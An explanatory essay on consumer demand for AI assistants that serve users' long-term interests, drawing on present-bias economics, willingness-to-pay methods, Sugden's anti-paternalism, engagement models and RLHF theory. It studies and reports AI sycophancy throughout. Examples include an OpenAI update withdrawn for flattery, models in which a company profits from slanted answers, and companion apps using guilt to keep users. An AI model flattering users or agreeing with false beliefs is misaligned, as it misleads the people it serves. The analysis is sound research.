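# Consumer demand for AI that serves long-term interests over momentary satisfaction

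## What the question asks and how it can be tested

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, write text and give advice, and most users could switch to another within a minute. Some of what makes an assistant pleasant, such as agreeing with the user or finishing their work for them, can leave them worse off later. The question about consumer demand is whether people, and the schools and employers that buy for them, will choose, keep and pay for an assistant that is better for them when a rival feels better in the moment. This has also become a question for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want and need.

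A student with an essay due in the morning can choose between two AI assistants. One will write the essay. The other will ask what the argument is and point out that the second paragraph undermines the first, but leave the writing to the student. At eleven at night, the first is very appealing. A week earlier, with the same values but more time before the deadline, the student might well have chosen the second.

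*Momentary satisfaction* is how good an interaction feels during it or just after, which is roughly what a rating, a thumbs-up or a wish to continue measures. *Long-term interests* are what a person would want from the assistant on reflection, and they are tested by the person's later wellbeing, learning or accuracy of belief. The two often don't conflict. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer a mode built around users' long-term wellbeing, but still accepts immediate preference as a reasonable target for summarising, coding and looking things up.

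The conflict is easiest to see in *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Praising a good poem is therefore not sycophantic. Anderson and colleagues also separate empathic support from endorsement, so an assistant can acknowledge that a break-up hurts without agreeing that the other person was a monster. A *candid assistant* respectfully gives its independent judgement, including unwelcome disagreement. An experiment that compares a warm flatterer with a rude critic is therefore weak evidence about demand for candour.

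Sycophancy describes what the assistant writes, so its effect on the user has to be measured separately. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 economic tasks, some of them after a chat with an AI model. The model offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chat, apparently because the slanted advice still contained useful information.

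Wellbeing, learning and truthfulness can also conflict. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' subjective wellbeing rose, but they knew less about the news. A single score for how well Facebook serves "long-term interests" would therefore depend on how much weight each result gets. Buyers also find some of these goods harder to judge than others. Exams eventually reveal poor learning, and people can feel their own wellbeing, though they may not know what is affecting it. But they may never discover that a pleasant claim was false, which makes truthful advice something like a *credence good*, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Evidence that people will pay to learn is therefore weak evidence that they will pay for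 someone to correct them.

Demand matters to alignment because of how companies train assistants. Usually, human raters compare responses and pick the one they prefer, and training makes responses like it more likely. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what benefits them over time. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Presumably the AI did what those doctors asked, so better methods for making AI follow instructions would not have protected them. A hospital that chose to buy a different product might have. What buyers ask for shapes what companies build, especially because companies find it easier to aim at what they can measure. The wellbeing mode that Anderson and colleagues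 propose would be opt-in, and users could overrule its pushback. They take seriously the objection that such an assistant could feel intrusive or moralising and put people off. The mode would change very little if nobody opted in, so the proposal depends on a guess about demand.

### Present bias

Economists have a compact model of the student's change of mind. *Present bias* means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that a person makes a plan in advance and abandons it when the moment comes. In the version that O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, analyse, a person adds up the utility of each period (roughly, how good or bad it is for them) but gives full weight only to the current one:

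U = u(now) + β × (sum of later utilities)

Here β lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 there is no present bias. The full formula has a second factor for ordinary impatience, which O'Donoghue and Rabin set aside in their main analysis.

Suppose the essay-writer gives the student 10 units on the night and nothing later, the tutor gives 2 on the night and 12 later, and β is 0.5. A week before, all of these units are in the future, so β halves them all.

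| When the student chooses | Essay-writer | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| On the night | 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 | 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 |
| A week ahead | 0.5 × (10 + 0) = 5 | 0.5 × (2 + 12) = 7 |

The student plans to use the tutor and then doesn't.

A β of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is a strong bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* pools 86 studies and estimates β at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. At 0.75, this student still chooses the tutor on the night, 11 to 10. More generally, the student prefers the tutor in advance if its later benefit exceeds 8, but drops it when the time comes if that benefit is below 8/β. Both conditions hold for benefits between 8 and 16 when β is 0.5, but only between 8 and about 10.7 when β is 0.75. At typical values, then, present bias reverses the student's choice only when the tutor's advantage is fairly small. A large and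 lasting preference for the essay-writer probably needs another explanation as well, such as students underestimating the later benefit or never noticing it.

The formula doesn't settle which of the two rankings is the student's real one. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that welfare comparisons are awkward when a person's preferences at different times conflict. They adopt the "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would now want their future behaviour to be. Judging long-term interests "on reflection" involves the same choice. A reader who thinks the student's preference at eleven at night counts just as much will draw different conclusions from the same experiments.

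It also matters whether the student foresees the change of mind. *Naive* users do not foresee their own present bias, while *sophisticated* users do. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who must miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films improve each week, from 3 units to 5, 8 and finally 13, and β is again 0.5. On the first Saturday the naive person puts the report off, because missing next week's film counts as a loss of only 2.5, against 3 for missing today's. They reason the same way on the next two Saturdays, and so miss the best film. The sophisticated person also waits on the first Saturday, but writes the report on the second, realising that they would otherwise put it off until the last.

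A naive student sees no reason to give up access to the essay-writer, since they fully expect to ignore it. Only a sophisticated one has a reason to want a *commitment device*, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own future choices. Real people seem to fall in between. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) paid participants to transcribe strings of characters over three days. They took on 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, but had predicted a gap of 10%. Their estimated β was 0.70 to 0.79, but they behaved as though they expected it to be 0.80 to 0.88. About three quarters foresaw the direction of their bias, if not its full size. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) estimated β at 0.83 in a seven-week experiment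 with similar tasks, and found evidence against substantial sophistication.

### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers can study what people want from an assistant by asking them, collecting their ratings, watching them choose between products, seeing what they will pay, or tracking whether they keep using it. Choices, payments and continued use are evidence of *revealed preference*, which is what people's actions, rather than their words, show they want.

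Stated wishes are better evidence of what people want than their reputation suggests. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people who two years earlier had written a few sentences on how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. People also write such statements away from the moment of temptation, as the long-run perspective requires. On the other hand, a person can ask for a strict tutor without having to put up with one. People also often struggle to put their wants into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that as few as two of a person's choices predicted their preferences as well as the instructions they had written for an AI.

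A rating usually comes within minutes of the conversation, so it is good evidence about momentary satisfaction, u(now), but measures little else. Much of the work on sycophancy relies on such judgements, including *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which reports a clear preference for AI that validates the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) goes further and compares how users perceive an assistant with what they think or produce after using it.

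In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann incentivized people's decisions about whether to use the same chatbot again, and found that adding sycophancy beyond the ordinary amount lowered usefulness, enjoyment and, less certainly, demand for reuse. The two experiments made different comparisons, so their results needn't conflict. But in both, people chose right after a chat. To detect present bias, researchers also have to offer the choice well in advance.

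Most of the data companies have is on *engagement*: how often and how long people use a product, and whether they return. They often collect it through *A/B tests*, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how such data can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. Its example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes someone will move the bowl away.

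In their model, a user meets a stream of items, such as posts or videos. After each one, an impulsive self continues automatically with some probability, and only when it doesn't does a reflective self decide whether to stay. Longer sessions would mean happier users if the impulsive self never acted. Because it does, a company can lengthen sessions either by giving the reflective self something worthwhile or by triggering the impulse more often, and it can't tell from session length alone which it has done. As the company triggers the impulse more, engagement rises steadily until the reflective self quits, and then it collapses.

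Payment can have the same problem. After four weeks off Facebook, participants in the study by Allcott and colleagues valued it less, which suggests that their earlier valuations had overstated its benefit to them.

Kirk and colleagues could compare several of these measures directly, because each participant talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. The assistant a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72.3% of the time. Ratings and other explicit judgements matched behaviour, such as which assistant people wrote to first and how much they wrote, only about 30 to 39% of the time. With four assistants, two unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time. The behavioural data cover only a few minutes within one session, so they can't show who would come back next month. Still, ratings and willingness to pay recorded in the same sitting seem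 to measure largely the same thing.

### How to get a truthful price

*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to get a product or feature. Asking people directly works badly, since anyone who thinks the answer will affect the price has a reason to understate it. A fixed-price offer avoids this problem but gives little information. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012) point out in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* that someone who buys at $2 might have been willing to pay $2.01 or $20.

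The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method (1964) avoids both problems. The buyer writes down a bid, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the buyer gets the product and pays the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose a month with the tutor is worth $8 to the student. The student's best bid is then exactly $8, whatever the price turns out to be. Bidding $5 doesn't lower the price, and it loses the sale if the price falls between $5 and $8. At a price of $6, for example, the student would miss a gain of $2. With a bid of $11, the student could have to pay $10 for something worth $8. If the price is under $5 or over $11, all three bids lead to the same result. Goethe tried something similar in 1797 to learn what a publisher thought one of his poems was worth, but his lawyer revealed the secret price.

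The method has weaknesses in practice. When Berry and colleagues sold water filters in northern Ghana, more people accepted fixed-price offers than the bids had predicted, and the researchers could not tell which figure was closer to ordinary demand. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes growing evidence that bids shift with the distribution of possible prices. The method also gives people a reason to bid honestly only when the sale is real. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid out of a cash endowment for the chance to use an AI tool and earn $0.50 if they succeeded at a task, so a careless bid could cost them money. Kirk and colleagues instead collected hypothetical bids of up to $10 for a weekly subscription. The bids and the ratings produced the same ranking of the four assistants, but the dollar amounts are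 less trustworthy.

An experimenter could take real bids at two dates. Suppose the student bids to have one assistant, and no other, on essay night, with payment due and felt that night. In the example, the student would bid up to 14 units for the tutor a week ahead but only 8 on the night, and would bid 10 for the essay-writer both times. If real students' bids for the tutor held steady as the deadline approached, present bias would be a poor explanation for their choosing the essay-writer.

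## The case for trusting what buyers choose

Perhaps the student's choice needs no correcting. People who think so tend to rely on one of two arguments, which are easy to confuse. The market argument is that people drop products that fail them, so companies make money by serving them well. The anti-paternalist argument is that an outsider who calls the student's choice "momentary" is putting their own values in place of the student's. Evidence about what happens to users could refute the market argument, which is a prediction, but it couldn't by itself settle who ought to decide what is good for them.

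### The market argument

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says ChatGPT should help people do what they came to do and then get back to their lives, so less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. It tells users that its goals are aligned with theirs, because people whom ChatGPT really helps will ask more of it and keep subscribing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company calls this aim "healthy engagement".

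Return visits avoid some of the trouble that Kleinberg and colleagues found with session length, because opening the app again the next morning usually takes a new decision. But that decision needn't be reflective. The student could come back at eleven at night all semester, with the same present bias each time, and would look like a loyal and satisfied customer. OpenAI ran into this problem with a version of ChatGPT that it withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version had brought people back more often in A/B tests.

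So the market argument needs a reason for a company to turn down an easy gain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that there is plenty the company could do to raise growth or revenue quickly at the expense of its long-term goal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, quotes him as proud of how rarely this distracts the company, though he admitted that it is sometimes tempted. The usual economic reason for resisting is reputation. A company does better by staying candid if

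chance of discovery × future profit lost > short-term gain from flattering

Suppose a candid assistant earns $10 a month in profit from each subscriber, and flattery would add $2. Suppose also that the company values each month's profit 10% less than the previous month's, partly because some subscribers will leave for unrelated reasons. The $10 monthly profit from next month onwards is then worth $90 today. If a subscriber who discovers the flattery leaves for good, candour is more profitable when the monthly chance of discovery is above 2/90, or about 2.2%. At 5%, the expected loss from flattery is $4.50, which exceeds the $2 gain, but at 1% it is only 90 cents, so flattery is more profitable.

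A threshold of 2.2% looks easy to meet, which is much of the argument's appeal. But the harm from flattery can take a long time to show. Suppose every subscriber is certain to find out, but only after a delay. The company collects its extra $2 a month in the meantime, while the loss moves further into the future and counts for less. In today's money:

| Subscriber finds out after | Gain from flattery by then | Later profit lost | What pays |
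|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2.00 | $90.00 | Candour |
| 6 months | $9.37 | $53.14 | Candour |
| 12 months | $14.35 | $28.24 | Candour |
| 24 months | $18.40 | $7.98 | Flattery |

Flattery becomes profitable when subscribers take about 17 months to discover it. If only half ever found out, a delay of one year would be enough. The argument for trusting buyers' choices is therefore stronger for poor learning, which an exam may expose within a semester, than for slowly fading professional skills or for credence goods such as truthful advice.

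People don't have to discover every problem themselves, however. OpenAI released its flattering update on a Friday, and by Sunday complaints from its most vocal users had persuaded it to restore the previous version. Millions of people who hadn't noticed the problem benefited. Complaints probably work best against blatant flattery. The restored version was itself one of the last couple of updates that Altman soon described as too sycophantic.

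The calculation also assumes that a disappointed subscriber leaves for good. Subscribers may stay because they have no better alternative or because they like the flattery. If discovery costs the company only a tenth of its future profit from a subscriber, candour is more profitable only when the monthly chance of discovery exceeds 22%.

### When a good reputation doesn't require the truth

The condition assumes that candour earns a good reputation. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) give one reason to doubt this. Suppose a user is 80% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A perfect source will say yes 80% of the time. A source that is right only 70% of the time will say yes 62% of the time, because it more often mistakes a yes for a no than the reverse. Hearing "yes" is therefore some evidence that the source is good, so a user can sensibly trust an assistant more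 for agreeing, which gives the assistant a reason to agree in order to gain trust.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study answers that are estimates rather than a yes or no. In their model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is, but the assistant may be less reliable in the user's field, such as tax law. The user doesn't know whether it is and judges from the answers. The company gets no reward for agreement. It only wants the assistant to look as reliable as advertised, because users leave once they are convinced that it isn't.

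Suppose the user expects a figure of 100 and the evidence points to 120. An assistant as reliable as advertised might put 80% of the weight on the evidence and answer 116. A less reliable one should put less weight on its evidence. If that weight is 50%, its honest answer is 110. Answering so close to the user's expectation reveals that the assistant is weaker, so the company does better if it exaggerates and answers above 110. When users are equally likely to check any answer, more checking reduces the exaggeration, but some exaggeration remains the company's best policy even if users check them all.

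Real users probably check more when an answer surprises them, so they check less when it is close to what they already believed. If the difference is large enough, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic. For example, the assistant might say 107 when its honest estimate is 110. In the model, full truthfulness is never the best policy for the weaker assistant, whatever the pattern of checking.

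This is a serious problem for the reputation argument, since the company in the model cares only about its reputation. But Cheng and Reshidi assume that users know how the company turns estimates into answers, which real users don't. The sycophancy also disappears as the assistant's reliability in the user's field approaches the advertised level, so concern for reputation should curb sycophancy better at companies whose products perform as advertised. In practice, Conlon and Schwardmann found little evidence that market forces or users' own selection make sycophancy more distorting.

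### Letting users choose the personality

A market can also serve people by offering variety. Someone might want blunt criticism of a draft and comfort after a break-up, and no single personality has to suit both. ChatGPT users can choose among several, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", or write their own instructions. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) similarly writes that ChatGPT mostly avoids flirtation by default, but that an adult who asks for it should get it. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* lists personality improvements and personalisation among OpenAI's priorities in March 2026.

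Custom instructions could help with present bias as well as with differences in taste. A user who writes "Don't write my essays for me, even if I ask" makes the choice in advance, and the instruction still applies when they are later tempted to ask. Such instructions could also express lasting preferences, as most of the written wishes that Kirk and colleagues collected did.

But the student can delete the instruction in a few seconds, so it works more as a reminder than as a commitment device, and a naive student won't see any need to write it. People who never open the settings get whatever personality the company chose, so the case for trusting the default rests entirely on the reputation argument. The presets show that someone who wants candour can ask for it, but not how many people do or whether they can tell if the "candid" setting is actually candid.

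### Who may judge

Robert Sugden, a behavioural economist at the University of East Anglia, makes the anti-paternalist argument at length in the book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Sugden accepts that people's choices shift with their circumstances, as decades of experiments have found, but not that these shifts are errors. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that economists who call them errors picture an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and then try to work out what this agent would have chosen. Nobody has explained how the inner agent is supposed to reason, and Sugden sees no psychological evidence that people have one.

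Collins (2018) retells an example from Robert Sugden's *The Community of Advantage*. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whatever is at the front of the display, which is sometimes cake and sometimes fruit. He has no false beliefs about either and is otherwise indifferent between them. If Joe had perfect intelligence, memory and self-control, he would still feel like eating whatever was at the front. These abilities would reveal no hidden preference for fruit, because his reasoning contained no mistake for them to correct.

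Sugden treats broken resolutions in the same way. Jane resolves at New Year to drink less, and later has an extra glass of wine in a restaurant. For Sugden, the resolution is no better a guide to what she really wanted than the extra glass, because the traditions of New Year encourage thoughts of temperance just as a restaurant encourages thoughts of wine. Jane weighed the same considerations twice and struck a different balance each time, which Sugden calls "a change of mind". On this view, the student who planned to use the tutor and then opened the essay-writer has also simply changed their mind.

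This complicates defining long-term interests as what people want "on reflection", because reflection is another circumstance that can affect what they want. Asking people about their long-term wellbeing makes them think about it, and they may then give it more weight than they usually do. Sugden cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing in life matters as much as you think it does while you are thinking about it.

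If there is no inner agent to consult, economists need another way to judge what is good for people, and Sugden proposes opportunity. A 30-year-old can prefer a larger pension without knowing whether the money will go on a cruise, a grandchild's first home or a charity. In the same way, people can value a wide choice of assistants before they know which one they will want. When questioners ask what he would do about the diets of obese people, Sugden answers that he is "not a benevolent autocrat". He would not interfere if he saw a stranger ordering an enormous breakfast.

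Sugden does support some rules for markets. Collins mentions clear pricing, cooling-off periods after high-pressure sales, and calorie counts on menus. Calorie counts haven't failed if people keep ordering the high-calorie dish. For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be publishing how often it agrees with false statements. A ban on flattery would be much harder to defend in Sugden's terms if users knew about the flattery and wanted it.

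Altman has said similar things more plainly. OpenAI uses the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" internally to mean giving people as much freedom as possible without causing harm or reducing anyone else's freedom. In October 2025, Altman said the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" in reply to critics of its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT.

Altman's position differs slightly from Sugden's. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes an August 2025 post in which he says that treating adults as adults sometimes includes pushing back, so that they get "what they really want". That sounds a lot like consulting the inner rational agent. Altman is more careful in another passage, which PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI* quotes. There he describes people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but don't know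 that it is nudging them away from their longer-term wellbeing, "however they define it". In this passage the users set the standard, and his complaint is that they don't know ChatGPT is moving them away from it.

OpenAI hasn't fully followed the principle either. It shelved the erotica plan in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). The company said it first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). The principle also doesn't cover minors. OpenAI enrols every under-18 it can detect in a version with no romantic language and a timer for Study Mode, its tutoring setting (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

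### When people disown their choices

The main reply to Sugden is that people themselves regret or reject some of their choices. If the student wishes they had used the tutor, an outsider who says they should have is agreeing with the student. But the student also chose not to use it, so the outsider is siding with one of the student's preferences over another.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to judge welfare when a person's choices conflict. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The student picks the tutor a week ahead and the essay-writer on the night, so neither is better by this test. But the tutor is better than a sloppier essay-writer worth 7 units on the night and nothing later, because the student prefers the tutor both in advance, by 7 to 3.5, and on the night,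 by 8 to 7. An outsider can say so without overruling any of the student's choices. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no test can settle more cases than this one without overruling a choice. It can still leave many cases open. When people are noticeably present-biased from day to day, the test may settle questions about short-term procrastination but not about retirement, or presumably about years of using an assistant.

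Bernheim and Rangel describe two positions on whether a choice made in advance should take priority over one made in the moment. Some people trust the advance choice because distance keeps temptation out of the decision. Others think that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment, and over-intellectualise it from far away. Asking the student which of the two choices they stand by doesn't settle the disagreement, because a student who answers ahead of time is again answering from a distance.

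Regret the next morning may be even weaker evidence. By then the student has already had the 10 units of relief and sees only the 12 units of later benefit they gave up. They might feel some regret even if the tutor had offered only 3 units of later benefit, which would have made the essay-writer the better choice both in advance and on the night.

Bernheim and Rangel do allow one kind of choice to be set aside, that of someone who misunderstands the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. They didn't want to be hit, so nobody has to treat stepping out as what they wanted. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from a simple knowledge test or from the person saying afterwards that they missed something.

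This exception applies better to sycophancy than to homework. A student who knows that an assistant that writes their essay will teach them nothing understands the options. Someone who prefers an assistant because they mistake its praise of their business plan for an honest assessment is more like the pedestrian. If they know the praise is empty and enjoy it anyway, the exception no longer applies.

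Sugden accepts that the simplest misunderstandings lead to mistaken choices, as when a woman picks a box of pears because she thinks it contains bananas. But he thinks economists find mistakes too readily. In one experiment Bernheim helped run, people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they saw its final payout or its rate of return. For people who misunderstood compound interest, the researchers treated the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that both descriptions are accurate and in everyday use, and that people's everyday decisions aren't wrong just because they don't know some financial mathematics. By the same reasoning, a user who doesn't understand how companies train AI assistants may still know which one they like.

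Sugden argues that people must acknowledge an error before anyone else corrects it. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they can welcome a regulator who reads it for them. Sugden doubts that car buyers would admit to neglecting fuel costs, so he rejects the argument that such neglect justifies fuel-economy rules.

Sugden concedes that some people recognise their self-control problems and would like to restrict their own future options. He admits that his book had little to say about them, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are. They may be fairly common, since most participants in the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues at least partly foresaw their present bias. But people who foresee that they will do less work tomorrow don't necessarily want someone to stop them. Even Sugden could accept that a student who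 pays to have the essay-writer blocked has disowned the choice to use it.

### How the two arguments come apart

In the reputation condition, flattery can be profitable either because users rarely discover it or because the company loses little when they do. The market argument fails in both cases, but the consequences for the anti-paternalist argument differ.

If users stay because they never find out that the AI flatters them, they are in the pedestrian's position. Their choices are weak evidence of whether they want flattery, and because Sugden supports clear information, they have a good claim to be told.

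Suppose instead that every subscriber reads a notice saying that the assistant praises almost everything. They keep paying, and two years later they are on average worse at their jobs and less happy than people who used a candid rival. Judged by these outcomes, the company has profited by serving them badly, so the prediction was wrong. Sugden's argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on people ending up better off. Outsiders could publish the results, urge people to switch or build something better. But Sugden would want subscribers who still preferred the flattering assistant to agree that they were making a mistake before anyone overruled them.

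## The case that competition rewards momentary satisfaction

The market argument relies on companies noticing when they serve people badly. Its critics reply that companies usually can't notice in time, and that a company which did would lose customers by acting on it. Their argument has four steps:

1. A company can measure ratings and return visits within days.
2. Benefits to a user's life take months or years to appear, and are hard to trace back to the assistant.
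3. Training and product decisions follow what the company can measure.
4. A company that refuses to follow those measurements loses users to companies that do.

Nobody involved has to want to harm anyone.

### Cheap signals and expensive ones

LawZero's *Are you the customer, or the product?*, a short guide from a non-profit AI safety organisation, describes a hypothetical user who has made money for three months in a row and wants to quit their job to day-trade. One assistant asks for the user's gut feeling about the risk and offers a daily check-in. Another tells them they have an edge most people never find. A third points out that three months is too short to separate skill from luck, and asks about taxes, fees and savings.

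An AI company soon knows whether a user gave a thumbs-up, kept talking or came back the next day. To learn whether the AI's advice was any good, the company would have to find the user a year later and work out what they would have done without it. As LawZero puts it, "the least costly signal wins out". This is also true of paying subscribers, because they give the company the same signals.

Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem: it is hard to tell which of many earlier actions caused a later result. In their example, someone keeps asking for reassurance about a love interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true each time. Repeated over weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, yet no single reply would earn a bad rating. If the user later regretted how things went, the company would have to guess which of dozens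 of replies were to blame.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human preferences, made a more general version of the argument before ChatGPT, in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, and machine learning makes that search far more powerful. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows which messages helped. Christiano draws the same contrast in other cases, such as between raising someone's reported life satisfaction and actually helping them live a good life.

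Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap within each pair. Companies that deliver value "as measured by profit" would eventually make most of their profit through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. People could hold this off for a while by noticing the problem, improving the measures and restricting the worst practices, until the system became too complex for human reasoning to correct. The essay describes what could happen if people fail to solve *intent alignment* (roughly, getting AI systems to try to do what people want) and isn't a forecast for the chatbot market. But a society could correct manipulation partly through customers who notice it and leave, so its pessimistic conclusion depends partly on how well customers can do that.

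Poor measurement can also lead a company to act against its own interests. In the earlier calculation, flattery that brought in an extra $2 a month was a bad bargain if subscribers discovered it after a year and left. But a two-week A/B test would show about a dollar of extra profit per subscriber and no lost subscribers. Concern for reputation helps only if someone at the company takes seriously a loss that hasn't yet appeared in the data.

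Better measurements are possible but cost more. Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring each reply for habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty. A company could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, or compare whole conversations by how much people later regret them. Comparing whole conversations costs the most, but somebody has to check even the cheapest method against real outcomes. The second step of the argument is therefore a claim about cost, and a company that expected candour to be profitable would have a reason to pay for better measurements.

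### When longer sessions leave people worse off

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, with its impulsive and reflective selves, allows a worked example. Welfare in the model is what the reflective self gets out of a session. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, and the impulsive self continues automatically with probability p. If the user opens the app at all, then on average:

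items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the part after they have had enough but keep going.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The part of the session the user wants then lasts five items on average, and each of those items leaves them 1 unit better off. Every item after that leaves them 1 unit worse off.

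| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Items per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0, because the user quits |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 nearly doubles engagement and cuts the user's welfare by four fifths. The company could also have reached nine items by making each one hold the user's real interest for longer. With no impulse (p = 0) and q at 8/9, the company would see the same session length, but the user's welfare would be 9.

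Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, the version that maximizes engagement leaves the user with exactly zero welfare. A company that took longer sessions as a sign of happier users would choose that version even if it earned no advertising revenue from time spent.

The conflict between engagement and welfare is less clear-cut when more compulsive items are also more valuable. Suppose the value of each item rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. Engagement and welfare now rise together at first, and welfare peaks at about 6.5 when sessions average 6.2 items. The company can then keep lengthening sessions to about 14.5 items, where welfare falls to zero. Engagement is a valid sign of value until welfare peaks, which would make it harder to notice when it stops being one.

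Impulse probably has less power over someone using an assistant than over someone watching a video feed, because the assistant's user normally has to type something to continue. The nearest equivalent to the feed's pull is a dangling question at the end of a reply, or the way some AI companion apps respond when users try to leave. In a study that LawZero cites, some of these apps used guilt or exaggerated affection.

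The model also creates a difficulty for the fourth step, about competition. Its reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly foresees what impulse will do. Offered one app worth 5 and another worth 1, it would open the first, so the company with the less compulsive app would win. For competition to reward compulsion, either impulse must also choose the app, or users must misjudge how they will use it. Suppose a partly naive user thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9. They expect a welfare of 1 but get −4, in sessions that average 14 items. They would keep opening an app they would be better off without, at least until they learned from experience.

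### How raters' tastes get into a model

What people like shapes an assistant's behavior through training as well as through product tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company uses raters' choices between responses to train a *reward model*, which scores responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people would pick. It then adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring responses, while limiting how far the assistant drifts from its starting point.

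This process can turn a mild taste into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and the assistant can only agree or correct them. Before training, it agrees 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the idealised version of RLHF that theorists usually study,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × 1.5^k

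where k measures how hard the company optimises. The assistant agrees 27% of the time when k is 1, 65% when it is 5, and 94% when it is 10. But if raters prefer the correction in 60% of comparisons, the same training with k at 5 cuts agreement from 20% to about 3%. Training exaggerates whichever way the raters lean.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this and test it on factual questions that include a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had an assistant write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic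 on those questions but less sycophantic on the others, so on most questions selecting for a high score favoured the truth.

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. Applying this penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is hard when the user only implies a belief. Still, a company can correct for some of its raters' preferences, and whether it does is partly a commercial decision.

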